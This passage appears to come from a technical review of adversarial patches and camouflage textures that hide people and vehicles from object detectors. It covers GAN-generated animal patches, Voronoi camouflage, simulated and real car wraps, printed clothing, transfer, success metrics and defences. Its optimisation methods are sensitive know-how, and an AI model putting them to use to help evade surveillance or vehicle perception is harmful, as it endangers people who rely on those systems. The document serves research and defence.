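The optimised textures most like animal prints come from generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains a generator to produce pictures that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. Hu, Kung and colleagues used BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet. Its inputs are a class, such as "dog", and a list of 120 latent numbers that control details such as pose and colours. The picture is P = G(z), where G is the generator and z is the list.

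The researchers fixed the class as "dog" and optimised the latent vector z instead of the pixels. Every update therefore produced another generated picture, and the goal was to find the dog that best hid people from the detector. To keep the picture realistic, they reset any number in z that left a chosen range. The default range of −50 to 50 was loose, since nearly all the latent numbers used to train BigGAN lie between −3 and 3.

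The patches were pasted onto people in 288 test photographs. The table gives AP for "person", with each detector's own results without a patch counted as 100. Each dog patch was optimised against the detector in its row. The conspicuous patch, by Thys and colleagues, was optimised against YOLO and was not restricted to natural pictures.

| Detector | Plain grey patch | Random patch | Dog patch | Conspicuous patch |
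|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 72.7 | 75.0 | 12.1 | 2.1 |
| YOLOv3 | 74.2 | 73.8 | 34.9 | 22.5 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 67.5 | 78.9 | 10.0 | 8.7 |
| YOLOv4 | 66.5 | 76.7 | 22.6 | 12.9 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 64.7 | 75.7 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 61.5 | 73.0 | 42.5 | 39.4 |

With YOLOv4-tiny, a grey rectangle lowered the score by 35 points, and the dog patch lowered it by 56 more. With Faster R-CNN, the dog patch lowered the score by only 19 points more than the rectangle did. The conspicuous patch was stronger than the dog patch against every detector, including Faster R-CNN, for which it was not optimised. Restricting the search to pictures of dogs therefore made the attack weaker.

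The effect also depended heavily on the detector. The dog patch optimised for YOLOv4-tiny gave an AP of 37.8 with YOLOv3 and 60.0 with Faster R-CNN. The grey patch gave almost the same AP with Faster R-CNN, so the optimisation added practically nothing against that detector.

The result also depends on the randomly chosen starting picture. When Hu, Kung and colleagues repeated the YOLOv4-tiny optimisation from three starting points, AP averaged 15.0 with a standard deviation of 4.4. A lower AP means a stronger attack, so the 8.7 in the table is better than a typical attempt.

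The experiment has no ordinary picture of a dog as a control. The grey and random patches show that covering part of a person is not enough to explain the result, but they do not show how much of the effect comes from the optimisation and how much from the dog's appearance. An unoptimised dog from the same generator would be the right control. "Dog" is also a COCO class, so a detector may label the patch "dog", and AP for "person" would not capture that detection.

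Other animals also worked. A patch resembling a bulbul, a songbird, gave an AP of 23.4 with YOLOv2. A penguin patch gave 12.6 with YOLOv3-tiny, and a peacock patch gave 25.2 with YOLOv4-tiny. Each was optimised against a different detector, so these scores do not show which animal is most effective. The researchers also generated patches resembling a Persian cat and an elephant but give no scores for them.

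They asked 24 people to mark the pictures that looked natural. Two of their patches got votes from 67% and 75% of the participants, compared with 8% for one by Thys and colleagues. In a second survey, a real photograph of a dog got 100% and one of their patches got 63%. When they varied the permitted range of latent numbers, the patches ranked as less natural were better at hiding people from the detector.

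In a physical test, one person wore a dog patch on a T-shirt and stood about two metres from the camera, next to someone in an ordinary shirt. YOLOv4-tiny always found the person in the ordinary shirt, but found the wearer only 24% to 38% of the time indoors and 43% to 44% outdoors. In further trials with a threshold of 0.5, the average confidence for the wearer facing the camera was 0.47 indoors and 0.50 outdoors. At a threshold of 0.25, the detector would probably have found the wearer much more often.

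Later tests by other researchers found weaker effects. Hu, Chu and colleagues repeated the animal-like patch over simulated clothes and tested it against Faster R-CNN. The patch hid the wearer in 67% of images when a detection required an IoU of at least 0.5, but in 44% when an IoU of 0.1 was enough. In the 23% of images that account for the difference, the detector still found the person but drew a badly fitting box. Random colours hid the wearer in less than 0.2% of images by either measure. Fang and colleagues put patches made with the GAN method on vehicles, and AP fell by only 4 to 10 points. Some of that drop may have occurred because the patches covered part of the vehicle.

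Hu, Kung and colleagues' results give little support to the suggestion in *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), a survey, that meaningful, object-like patterns survive capture by real cameras better than random ones. When they applied rotation, creases, blur and other changes together, AP with the dog patch rose to 63.4, close to the grey patch's score without those changes. Optimising the patch under all of these changes lowered AP only to 60.4. They did not test a conspicuous patch in the same way, so it may have done no better.

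Methods other than GANs can produce such patches. Huang and colleagues' method, which starts from a natural image, also produced dog-like patterns. When Hu, Kung and colleagues tested one of these patterns as a single patch against Faster R-CNN, AP was 61.9, no lower than with plain grey. The pattern was meant to cover several parts of a person's clothing, so a single-patch test may understate its effect. Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion to Confusion*, replaced the GAN with a diffusion model, which creates a picture by removing noise step by step. They report more natural patches but describe the attack performance only as "acceptable".

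No published attack appears to optimise a leopard, zebra or giraffe print. The animal-like patches are rectangular pictures of an animal, often with a recognisable face, whereas a print repeats a coat pattern over a surface. The patches' scores therefore cannot be used to judge an optimised print, still less a zebra-print coat from a shop.

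## Optimised textures tested on images and in simulation

Hu, Kung and colleagues' study of dog patches lacked a control that looked similar to the patches. The best control is a reference pattern, which has the same style and colours as the optimised one but random shapes. Few studies include one. An exception is *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), by researchers at the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. The paper's patterns resemble splinter camouflage, a military style of sharp-edged patches.

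### Camouflage made from movable points

A Voronoi diagram divides a surface into cells, each containing the area closest to one seed point. The Fraunhofer researchers placed 256 seeds on a pattern of 256 × 256 pixels and gave each seed a colour from a fixed palette. The optimiser can only move the seeds, so it adjusts 512 coordinates instead of the 196,608 colour values in a pattern optimised pixel by pixel. Each cell is a solid patch of one palette colour, so the method needs no penalties for rough texture or unprintable colours.

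Giving each pixel only the colour of its nearest seed would leave no useful gradient. Like Hu, Chu and colleagues with their fixed palette, the researchers therefore blend the colours, but here the weights depend on the distance to each seed:

wᵢ = e^(−dᵢ/τ) ÷ Σₖ e^(−dₖ/τ)

pixel colour = Σᵢ wᵢcᵢ

Here dᵢ is the distance from the pixel to seed i, cᵢ is that seed's colour, and τ is the temperature, which the researchers set to 0.001. If coordinates run from 0 to 1 and the two nearest seeds are 0.100 and 0.102 away, the second seed's weight is e^(−2), or 0.135, times the first's, so the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. If the second seed were 0.110 away, its weight would be less than 0.0001. Colours therefore mix only in a very thin line along the borders, but this mixing is enough to produce a gradient.

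The researchers optimised patterns against YOLOv10b in five palettes and compared them with three random patterns per palette. They ran three main tests:

- **Clothing:** They replaced the clothes of computer-rendered people from the 3DPeople dataset with the pattern.
- **New backgrounds:** They cut out the same people and placed them in other scenes.
- **COCO boxes:** They pasted a rectangular piece of the pattern inside the box around each person in COCO photographs. They had optimised these patterns on a different set of photographs, InriaPerson.

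The table gives AP for "person" on a scale of 0 to 1, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. "Ref." is the reference pattern and "opt." is the optimised one.

| Palette | Clothing, ref. | Clothing, opt. | New backgrounds, ref. | New backgrounds, opt. | COCO boxes, ref. | COCO boxes, opt. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Spring | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Coastal | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
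| Sahara | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Urban 1 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Night 1 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.41 |

On clothing, optimisation lowered AP by 0.32 to 0.43. The reference patterns had the same colours and number of cells, so neither the palette nor the splinter style can explain the difference. On COCO photographs, optimisation lowered AP by only 0.02 to 0.06.

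Clothing covers more of a person than a pasted rectangle does, but this does not fully explain the larger effect. When the researchers put the patterns from the COCO test on the rendered clothes, AP fell only from 0.86–0.89 to 0.79–0.81. The patterns optimised for clothing were also weak as rectangles on COCO, where AP was 0.38–0.41. The effect was large only when they both optimised and tested a pattern on rendered clothing. They suggest that InriaPerson had too few images to produce a strong pattern. The clothing patterns may also exploit some feature of the 3DPeople renderings that real photographs would lack. Testing them on photographs with outlined clothing would help to settle this.

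The paper gives no AP for people in plain clothes, so the effect of wearing an unoptimised Voronoi pattern is unknown. If plain clothes had scored 0.80, for example, the random Coastal pattern would have lowered AP by 0.21 and the optimisation by another 0.33. The drop from the random pattern could be considerable, since Van der Burg and colleagues' detector was much less confident about a man in a fractal suit than in a plain one.

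When the Fraunhofer researchers kept the optimised cells but replaced the whole palette, the patterns did about as well as random ones. The false edges were still in the same places, so edges alone cannot explain the attack, which depends on particular colours in particular cells. Changing one colour weakened the patterns less. In the worst case the researchers mention, lightening a dark green almost to lime raised AP by about 0.17. Some changes of hue made the pattern stronger. Even so, an attacker would have to reproduce the palette fairly accurately on cloth.

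The patterns also worked on other versions of YOLO. Across several sizes of YOLOv9, v10, v11 and v12, AP was on average about 0.37 lower with the optimised patterns than with the reference patterns. The drop ranged from 0.18 for YOLOv9e to 0.51 for YOLOv10s. But the smallest models had scored about 0.20 lower on the reference patterns, so a small drop does not always mean that a model is robust. The study did not test detectors outside the YOLO family.

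The researchers conclude that people cannot tell the optimised patterns from ordinary Voronoi patterns, though they report no experiment with human observers.

### A simulated car

Studies of vehicles often use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and paint the same virtual car, an Audi E-Tron. In *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025) computed a texture for this car to fool the YOLOv3 detector and improved two steps of the usual optimisation loop.

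A distant car takes up few pixels, so each image provides gradients for only scattered points on the texture. Liang and colleagues' first improvement is to copy each gradient to nearby points that have none, so that whole areas of paint change together.

The second deals with conflicts between views. Suppose a texture has just two numbers, and the gradients are (1, 0) from the front and (−0.5, 1) from the side. Their average is (0.25, 0.5), so the side view cancels half of what the front view contributes. Liang and colleagues start with the view in which the attack performs worst, then remove from each later gradient any part that points along or against the earlier ones. If the front view comes first, the side gradient becomes (0, 1) and the average becomes (0.5, 0.5).

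On a scale of 0 to 100, AP at an IoU of 0.50 was 90.2 with normal paint and 2.2 with the optimised texture. Without the two improvements, the texture gave an AP of 11.8. The previous best method, RAUCA, gave 13.2.

With the camera at ground level, AP fell from 97.6 to 12.5, and at elevations of 15° or more it fell to 0. Liang and colleagues attribute the weaker result at ground level to the tyres, which the texture does not cover and which are easiest to see from there. At 60°, YOLOv3's AP was only 45.3 even for the normal car.

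They did not test a random texture. The nearest substitute is DAS, an older optimised texture that gave an AP of 86.8, only slightly below normal paint. This suggests that an odd paint job alone does not necessarily hide the car from YOLOv3, but one pattern is weak evidence.

### Vehicles repainted by image editing

Fang and colleagues trained an image-editing model to repaint vehicles in photographs. They compared their optimised images with control images made by the same method without the detection loss. The control images use the same two styles, surroundings and scene, but are not meant to defeat a detector.

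The experiments used COCO photographs and LINZ, a set of aerial photographs from New Zealand. ViTDet is a transformer-based detector. The table shows average precision (AP) at an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.50, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Photographs and style | Detector | Original | Repainted, not optimised | Repainted and optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, surroundings | Faster R-CNN | 85.6 | 67.2 | 15.0 |
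| COCO, scene | Faster R-CNN | 85.6 | 65.1 | 16.6 |
| COCO, surroundings | ViTDet | 91.4 | 73.6 | 19.2 |
| COCO, scene | ViTDet | 91.4 | 72.1 | 12.5 |
| LINZ, surroundings | Faster R-CNN | 98.3 | 92.4 | 18.3 |
| LINZ, scene | Faster R-CNN | 98.3 | 77.2 | 27.5 |
| LINZ, surroundings | ViTDet | 97.8 | 85.2 | 13.7 |
| LINZ, scene | ViTDet | 97.8 | 52.9 | 11.1 |

The last column comes from the paper's main results. In the supplement, which reports the control, the COCO and LINZ figures for the optimised images appear to be swapped.

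On COCO, repainting alone lowered AP by 18 to 21 points, and optimisation lowered it by another 49 to 60. On LINZ, the share of the drop due to repainting varied more. When the researchers gave cars the style of a feature of the scene, ViTDet's AP fell by 45 points without optimisation and by another 42 with it.

The large loss without optimisation makes sense in photographs taken from directly above, where a car is a small shape with few visible details. If it also has the texture of grass or a roof, little distinguishes it from its surroundings. This form of camouflage, called background matching, can evidently produce much of the effect of an attack described as adversarial.

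### People seen from drones

In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed clothing to hide people from detectors on drones. They rendered moving people in many poses, sizes and lighting conditions. They generated the texture with a diffusion model and kept it close to military colours such as jungle green and desert yellow.

The success rate is the share of cases in which the detector fails to find the person. A detection required a confidence of 0.5 and an IoU of 0.1. The table gives success rates in per cent for two textures, one optimised against Faster R-CNN and the other against YOLOv8.

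| Detector tested | Optimised against Faster R-CNN | Optimised against YOLOv8 |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 93.0 | 53.7 |
| Mask R-CNN | 95.6 | 78.7 |
| RetinaNet | 89.7 | 58.0 |
| FCOS | 95.6 | 68.5 |
| SSD | 78.4 | 57.1 |
| YOLOv3 | 40.3 | 24.6 |
| YOLOv8 | 66.1 | 66.9 |
| YOLOv9 | 56.3 | 13.6 |

The texture optimised for Faster R-CNN did almost as well against YOLOv8 as the one optimised for YOLOv8. The YOLOv8 texture was weak against YOLOv9, so textures do not always transfer between detectors of the same family, despite the Voronoi results.

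The study has no figures for plain clothes or a random pattern, but results for older attacks give a rough idea of this missing baseline. Hu, Chu and colleagues' camouflage clothing hid people from Faster R-CNN in only 3.6% of cases, so that detector evidently still finds people in many bold garments. SSD, an older detector, missed people in at least 24.8% of cases with every texture tested, so it may also miss many people in ordinary clothes.

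The views are also less typical of drones than the title suggests. Yan and colleagues trained the texture with the camera only 2° to 18° above the horizontal. At 18°, a drone flying 50 metres up would be about 154 metres away horizontally. The simulated results therefore do not show how the clothing performs from directly overhead, where the camera would see mostly the head and shoulders.

### What limits transfer

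Liang and colleagues' texture for YOLOv3 also worked on five other detectors, but less well on each of them:

| Detector | AP, normal paint | AP, optimised texture |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (attacked) | 90.2 | 2.2 |
| DETR | 97.6 | 6.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 95.7 | 14.6 |
| YOLOX | 95.3 | 22.7 |
| Mask R-CNN | 97.7 | 28.1 |
| PVT | 90.4 | 28.3 |

All six detectors were trained on COCO, which may make transfer easier, since detectors trained on the same photographs are likely to share some weaknesses. A detector that a company trained on its own images would be a harder test.

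As with the table for YOLOv3, these drops include whatever a random texture would have caused. Fang and colleagues' control allows an estimate of that share. Their images optimised against Faster R-CNN lowered ViTDet's AP on COCO from 91.4 to 40.0, averaged over both styles, but repainting alone lowered it to about 73. So only about 33 of the 51 points lost came from weaknesses that the two detectors share.

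Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, identify several obstacles to transfer between detectors. A texture optimised against one detector tends to overfit, exploiting quirks that other detectors lack. Optimising against several detectors at once should help, but fooling each one may require a different change to the same patch of paint, and the changes can cancel out. Adding a detector very similar to one already in the group helps little.

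To choose a varied group, they measure how similar two detectors' gradients are:

similarity = (gₐ · g_b) ÷ (|gₐ| × |g_b|)

Here gₐ and g_b are the gradients from the two detectors. The result is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues started with the least similar pair of detectors and kept adding the one most different from the rest. The final set was YOLOv3, ConvNeXt, Swin-T and ViTDet.

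They handle conflicts between the detectors' gradients separately in each small square of the texture, because two detectors' gradients may conflict on the car's door but not on its roof. Within each square, they adjust the gradients so that none opposes another, then give more weight to detectors the texture has not yet fooled. They also add a loss that weakens the detectors' internal features, on the theory that different networks represent a car in similar ways before producing their final scores.

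In CARLA, the texture brought the confidence score below 50% in 76.8% of cases for the four attacked detectors, 82.1% for other convolutional networks and 80.0% for other transformers. When the texture was optimised without the loss on internal features, the rates fell to 57.9%, 68.8% and 64.9%. Adding a fifth detector, RTMDet, made little difference because the other four already covered its gradients well.

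The texture did better on detectors it was not optimised against, probably because some of the four it was optimised against are unusually hard to fool. A related experiment also suggests this. A texture optimised against Swin-T and YOLOv3 reduced AP from 93.8 to 41.5 for Swin-T, but from 89.8 to 21.8 for Cascade R-CNN, which was not used in the optimisation. A transfer score therefore depends on how robust the new detector is, as well as on how similar it is to the detectors used in optimisation.

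Liu and colleagues give no success rate for a normal car or an unoptimised texture. They tested at distances of up to 40 metres, where some detectors may already give an ordinary car a low score.

An attack that aims for a precise error can transfer much less well to other detectors. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), the camouflage is meant to shift the 3D box that a driving system draws around a vehicle, rather than hide the vehicle. On a detector it was not designed for, the largest shift in the final frame was only 0.13 metres. The researchers suggest that each detector converts camera images into an overhead map in its own way, so a subtle shift in one does not carry over to another.

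### Why results from different papers are hard to compare

The studies count success differently:

| Study | Measure | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* | AP | IoU requirements from 0.50 to 0.95, averaged |
| Liang and colleagues | AP | IoU of at least 0.50 |
| Liu and colleagues | Success rate | Confidence below 50% |
| Yan and colleagues | Success rate | No "person" box with an IoU of 0.1 and a confidence of 0.5 |

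Other studies count only objects that the detector found before the attack. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026), a study of multi-camera driving systems, defines the attack success rate in its real-world tests as the share of vehicles that the system detects in clean paint but misses in camouflage.

The same test result can be reported as three different figures. Suppose that a detector finds 80 of 100 cars in normal paint, but only 20 of those 80 in camouflage, and none of the others. The attack's success rate is 80% if calculated over all 100 cars and 75% if calculated over only the 80 found at first, while recall falls by 60 percentage points. Liang and colleagues report gains of 11.03% and 13.46% in "attack success rate", but these are differences in AP between their texture and RAUCA's.

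The IoU requirement can matter even more. Yan and colleagues tested an older clothing texture, AdvTexture, against Faster R-CNN. Its success rate was 8.1% when a box needed an IoU of only 0.01 to count as a detection, and 62.2% when it needed 0.5. As in Hu, Chu and colleagues' tests of the animal-like patch, in most of the additional successes the detector still drew a box, but it fitted badly.

Test conditions differ too. In Liang and colleagues' tests, RAUCA's texture gave an AP of 13.2 at sunset and 29.6 at noon, so choosing one time of day could make an attack look twice as strong. *ALLUDE* (Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a common test system that offers ten objects, nine kinds of weather and light, five camera paths and three detectors (YOLOv11, Faster R-CNN and DETR). In its tests, three published car textures (CAMOU, RAUCA and FCA) became less effective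 in varied weather and with a moving camera.

Phute and colleagues also sampled 100 combinations of object, scene, weather, camera path, detector and optimiser. In 14 of them, the detector failed to find the object even without an attack. A success rate over all cases would count those failures as successful attacks, so they use mAP instead. But mAP still needs a baseline, because poor visibility lowers it too.

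They also identify a problem with simulations that paste a pattern onto finished images instead of applying it to the object before rendering. An error of a few pixels can change how the pattern looks from one frame to the next, which would not happen with a real printed pattern. They argue that this can make an attack seem stronger than it is.

### Defences, and attackers who adapt

The simplest defence is to filter the image before detection. Fang and colleagues tried two common filters on their optimised COCO images. With the surroundings as the style, denoising raised Faster R-CNN's AP from 15.0 to 29.8 and smoothing raised it to 21.4, compared with 85.6 for the original photographs. Filters remove fine detail, but these attacks change the appearance of the whole vehicle.

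Other defences search for suspicious areas and cover or blur them. They are hard to compare because researchers have tested them on different attacks. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compared 11 defences against 13 patch attacks on 11 detectors, using 94,000 images. It found that how accurately a defence locates patches is a poor measure of how well it protects the detector. The defences did particularly badly against patches that look natural.

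Adversarial training changes the detector itself. At each step, the developers compute a pattern that harms the current detector, then train the detector to give the right answer despite it. The aim is to find

min over θ of E[max over T of loss(θ, T)]

where θ stands for the detector's internal parameters, T for the attacker's pattern and E for the average over training images. In contrast to training on ordinary camouflage, such as Stein and colleagues' edited photographs, the patterns change as the detector improves. Computing them for every batch of images is expensive, and the detector may still be vulnerable to kinds of pattern that it never met. *PBCAT* (2025) uses patches in training with the aim of protecting against textures as well, and reports a significant improvement over earlier defences.

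A fair test of a defence must let the attacker optimise a new texture against the defended detector. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) applied this test to Faster R-CNN in simulation. Two defences, one of them adversarial training, had held up better than the others against a clothing texture optimised on the undefended detector. The standard was low, since the researchers called a defence hard to attack if AP stayed above 7 out of 100. When they optimised textures against these two defences directly, adversarial training gave the better result, an AP of 5.97, which is practically no protection.

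More recent work reports better results. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, combine adversarial training with a filter that looks for unusually strong contrast. Their filter uses a wavelet transform, which measures differences between neighbouring areas at several scales. In the simplest case, it compares two pixels:

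detail = (second pixel − first pixel) ÷ √2

Two pixels with brightness 0.9 and 0.1 give a detail value of −0.57, and two equal pixels give 0. The transform then repeats the comparison on coarser versions of the image, which picks up larger areas of colour. Samples of optimised patches and clothing textures had higher contrast than ordinary photographs at five of the six scales. The defence blurs areas where the contrast exceeds a threshold, then passes the image to an adversarially trained detector.

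Zhang and colleagues tested this defence against attackers who optimised their patterns with it in place. They report an AP at an IoU of 0.50 that was 21.73% higher than with earlier defences, apparently meaning percentage points. This is the most encouraging recent result against textures, but the earlier defences were weak, so the detector may still lose much of its normal accuracy. The researchers also ran the attacks themselves, and outsiders may find a stronger one.

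The filter reacts to contrast, whether or not anyone optimised the pattern. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that conspicuous T-shirt patterns can overlap with adversarial ones in this respect. Zebra stripes or giraffe patches might therefore also trigger the blurring, which could remove a misleading print but could also blur a real zebra.

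## Clothes and vehicles: physical trials and field reports

A pattern usually loses some of its effect when it is printed, because ink, fabric or film, weather and a real camera all change how it looks. In a simulation, researchers choose the light, the camera and the exact colour of every point on the texture. Three clothing trials published between 2019 and 2023 tested printed patterns on detectors that are now old, so their success rates are mainly of historical interest. Their controls are still informative because they include bold patterns that nobody optimised to fool a detector.

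### Posters, paper dolls and sweatshirts

Wu and colleagues first tested printed posters that a person held in front of the body. They photographed ten posters at 15 locations, from two distances and at two heights, for a total of 630 photographs including those with no poster. The optimised posters lowered the detectors' scores, but less than the same patterns did in edited images.

One of the ten posters was the pattern for YOLOv2 turned upside down. It had the same colours, shapes and contrast as the upright version but was much less effective. Wu and colleagues conclude that the upright pattern exploits something specific that the detector has learned, and that a similar pattern would not work. This control is stricter than a random pattern in the same style, because only the orientation differs.

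Wu and colleagues made "paper dolls" to find out why printing weakened the patterns. They printed 20 COCO photographs, laid small printed patches over the objects and photographed the result. Paper dolls have no folds or outdoor lighting, so if these were the main problem, the patches should have worked nearly as well as in edited images. They worked only slightly better than the posters. Wu and colleagues therefore attribute most of the loss to the camera, which divides the scene into pixels, processes the colours and compresses the file. They ran this test only on YOLOv2.

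They then printed eight sweatshirts and photographed one person in each of them at ten locations, from the front and back and from two distances. This gave 40 photographs per sweatshirt, plus 40 of the person in ordinary clothes. The sweatshirts with YOLOv2 patterns hid the wearer from YOLOv2 about half the time but transferred poorly to other detectors. With 40 photographs, a 50% rate has a margin of error of at least 15 percentage points.

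Larger patterns worked better than smaller ones. Simulating fabric folds during the optimisation made the sweatshirts less effective, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the simulation making the search harder. The detector FCOS was the easiest to fool with posters but resisted the sweatshirts. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because a printed shirt looks more like the clothes in the training images than a poster does.

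### Clothing that works from several sides

To cover whole garments, Hu, Huang and colleagues optimised the input of an image generator as a small tile that repeats without a seam. They scored random crops of the generated pattern so that any part of the fabric would fool the detector. This let them print as much fabric as they needed for T-shirts, skirts and dresses.

Three people wore each garment and turned slowly in front of a camera two metres away, once indoors and once outdoors. The researchers took 32 frames from each of the garment's six videos, 192 in total. A frame counted as a success if no "person" box above the confidence threshold had an IoU of more than 0.5. They averaged the success rate over nine thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.9.

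The clothes' success rate against YOLOv2 was close to 100% when the wearer's front or back faced the camera. It fell when the wearer stood sideways, because less of the fabric faced the camera. A dress had a success rate of 89%, a T-shirt 77% and a skirt 29%. The clothes also became less effective as the wearer moved away from the camera.

Averaging over thresholds makes these rates look high. A wearer whose score is 0.45 in every frame counts as hidden at five of the nine thresholds, which gives a success rate of 56%. At the default threshold of 0.25, the detector would find that person in every frame.

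The IoU requirement of 0.5 inflates the success rates further, as it did in Yan and colleagues' test of this kind of texture. In Hu, Chu and colleagues' test on simulated clothes, the success rate against Faster R-CNN was 99.98% with a requirement of 0.5, 21.7% with 0.1 and 1.4% with 0.01. Badly fitting boxes may therefore also explain much of the high rate against Faster R-CNN in the physical trial.

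Hu, Chu and colleagues tested their own camouflage-like clothing against Faster R-CNN, using the requirement of 0.1. Three actors wore three versions. Random camouflage never hid them, and camouflage optimised without simulating the fabric's movement hid them in 19.3% of frames. Adding the simulated movement raised the rate to 85.9%. Wu and colleagues found the opposite with folds, probably because they bent a flat picture, whereas Hu, Chu and colleagues deformed a 3D model of the clothes.

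| Trial | Wearers | Detector | Random pattern | Optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 1 | YOLOv2 | Not tested on clothes | About 50% |
| Hu, Huang and colleagues | 3 | YOLOv2 | 8.7% | 74.3% |
| Hu, Huang and colleagues | 3 | YOLOv3 | 0% | 70.1% |
| Hu, Huang and colleagues | 3 | Faster R-CNN | 0% | 93.0% |
| Hu, Huang and colleagues | 3 | Mask R-CNN | 0% | 85.5% |
| Hu, Chu and colleagues | 3 | Faster R-CNN | 0% | 85.9% |

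The camouflage lost little effectiveness when printed, since its success rate in simulation was 99.4%. But the physical test was at close range. The rate stayed above 61.5% at distances under four metres, and many surveillance cameras are farther away than that. The camouflage's success also depends on the detector. In simulation, the version optimised against Faster R-CNN hid people from YOLOv3 only 23.3% of the time.

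The random patterns hid almost nobody, although some were as colourful as the optimised ones. This result may not hold for other objects. The people in COCO's photographs wear all kinds of clothes, so garish shirts are not unusual in the training data of a detector that uses them. Horses and army trucks vary much less in colour and pattern, so unusual colours or markings could affect their detection more.

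### An optimised wrap on a full-size car

Researchers usually test vehicle textures on scale models, because wrapping a real car is expensive and slow. Di, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, wrapped a Peugeot 307 sedan in printed matte film. They believe this is the first measured test of an optimised texture over a whole real car. Their paper is a March 2026 preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

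The texture came from an earlier project, which had optimised it against YOLOv3 for a different car. Di and colleagues matched the hood, doors, roof and trunk of the two cars, resized each piece and blended the seams. The existing print was for a 1:24 scale model, so they used a neural network to enlarge it and fill in detail.

They took 394 photographs of the car outdoors, with and without the wrap. They turned the car to face north, south, east and west, walked around it at two distances, and photographed it from a roof about two storeys up. All six detectors were standard versions trained on COCO, and the confidence threshold was 0.25. The table gives the share of photographs in which the detector missed the car, and the AP (from 0 to 100) at an IoU of 0.50.

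| Detector | Missed, plain car | Missed, wrapped car | AP, plain car | AP, wrapped car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 3.9% | 17.0% | 98.8 | 94.1 |
| YOLOv8 | 4.7% | 10.5% | 98.7 | 95.9 |
| YOLO11 | 4.4% | 7.4% | 99.0 | 97.2 |
| RT-DETR | 0.0% | 2.5% | 99.5 | 98.4 |
| SSD | 14.1% | 12.7% | 99.5 | 98.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 13.6% | 10.4% | 97.4 | 92.0 |

SSD and Faster R-CNN missed the wrapped car less often than the plain one, but the wrap is unlikely to have made the car easier to detect. Di and colleagues give one possible reason: about a week passed between the two sets of photographs while the film was printed and fitted. If a change of weather or camera position can lower the miss rate by three points, it can also raise it by three points, and the increases for YOLO11 and RT-DETR are no larger than that. The 13-point increase for YOLOv5 is harder to explain this way.

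AP fell for all six detectors, which Di and colleagues take as confirmation that the attack works. But AP averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, a stricter measure, rose slightly for YOLOv8 (from 87.9 to 88.4) and RT-DETR (from 88.3 to 90.7).

Many of the misses also seem to have been narrow. AP includes boxes that score below the 0.25 threshold, so a detector that misses 17% of the cars but has an AP of 94 has probably drawn correct low-scoring boxes around many of the missed cars. In one photograph where the attack failed, the score fell from 0.90 to 0.74 and the label stayed correct. When the attack succeeded, the detectors either found nothing or gave the car a label such as "vase", "skateboard" or "suitcase".

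The trial had no car with a random pattern, so an unfamiliar paint job may explain part of the increase for YOLOv5. Reference patterns on clothes hid almost nobody, but the same may not be true of cars, because a car with a busy pattern over its whole body is probably rarer in COCO than a person in a busy shirt.

### Why the effect shrank outdoors

Di and colleagues compared the real car with a simulated car and a scale model. The table gives the miss rate without and with the camouflage.

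| Setting | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | RT-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 28.8% → 59.5% | 29.2% → 63.2% | 13.1% → 63.3% |
| Scale model | 31.6% → 19.8% | 39.7% → 47.3% | 32.8% → 62.8% |
| Real car | 3.9% → 17.0% | 4.7% → 10.5% | 0.0% → 2.5% |

The paper describes the effect on the real car as about 60% weaker than in simulation. That is accurate for YOLOv5, where the increase in misses fell from 30.7 points to 13.1, but the effect shrank by 83% for YOLOv8 and 95% for RT-DETR.

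Something about the real car or the photographs must have weakened the texture. Transfer between detectors cannot explain this difference, because the texture, though computed against YOLOv3, worked well on all three detectors in simulation.

The photographs of the real car may have been easier for the detectors, which missed 13% to 29% of the plain cars in simulation but at most 5% of the plain real ones. A texture that lowers a score by 0.16, as in the example above, can hide a car that would otherwise score 0.35, because the result, 0.19, is below the threshold, but it cannot hide one that would score 0.90. The same loss of confidence would therefore cause many more misses in a set of difficult images. Di and colleagues do not separate this effect from the losses caused by printing.

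Moving the pattern to a different car must also have weakened the attack. The optimiser had computed each patch of colour for a particular place on a particular body, and Di and colleagues had to stretch and crop the pieces to fit the Peugeot. Enlarging the print from 1:24 scale blurred some of the detail. The windows, wheels and headlights had to stay bare so that the car could be driven, and the detectors could still use them. In some photographs, this led the detectors to label the car as, for example, a "truck" or "bus" instead of missing it.

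Printing also changes colours. Di and colleagues checked the texture with the same kind of printability score that Thys and colleagues used, and adjusted colours where necessary. The film and the light also affect the colour that reaches the camera. Di and colleagues chose matte film because glare adds bright spots that are not part of the pattern. Colour shifts could matter a good deal, judging by how strongly the Fraunhofer researchers' Voronoi patterns depended on their palette.

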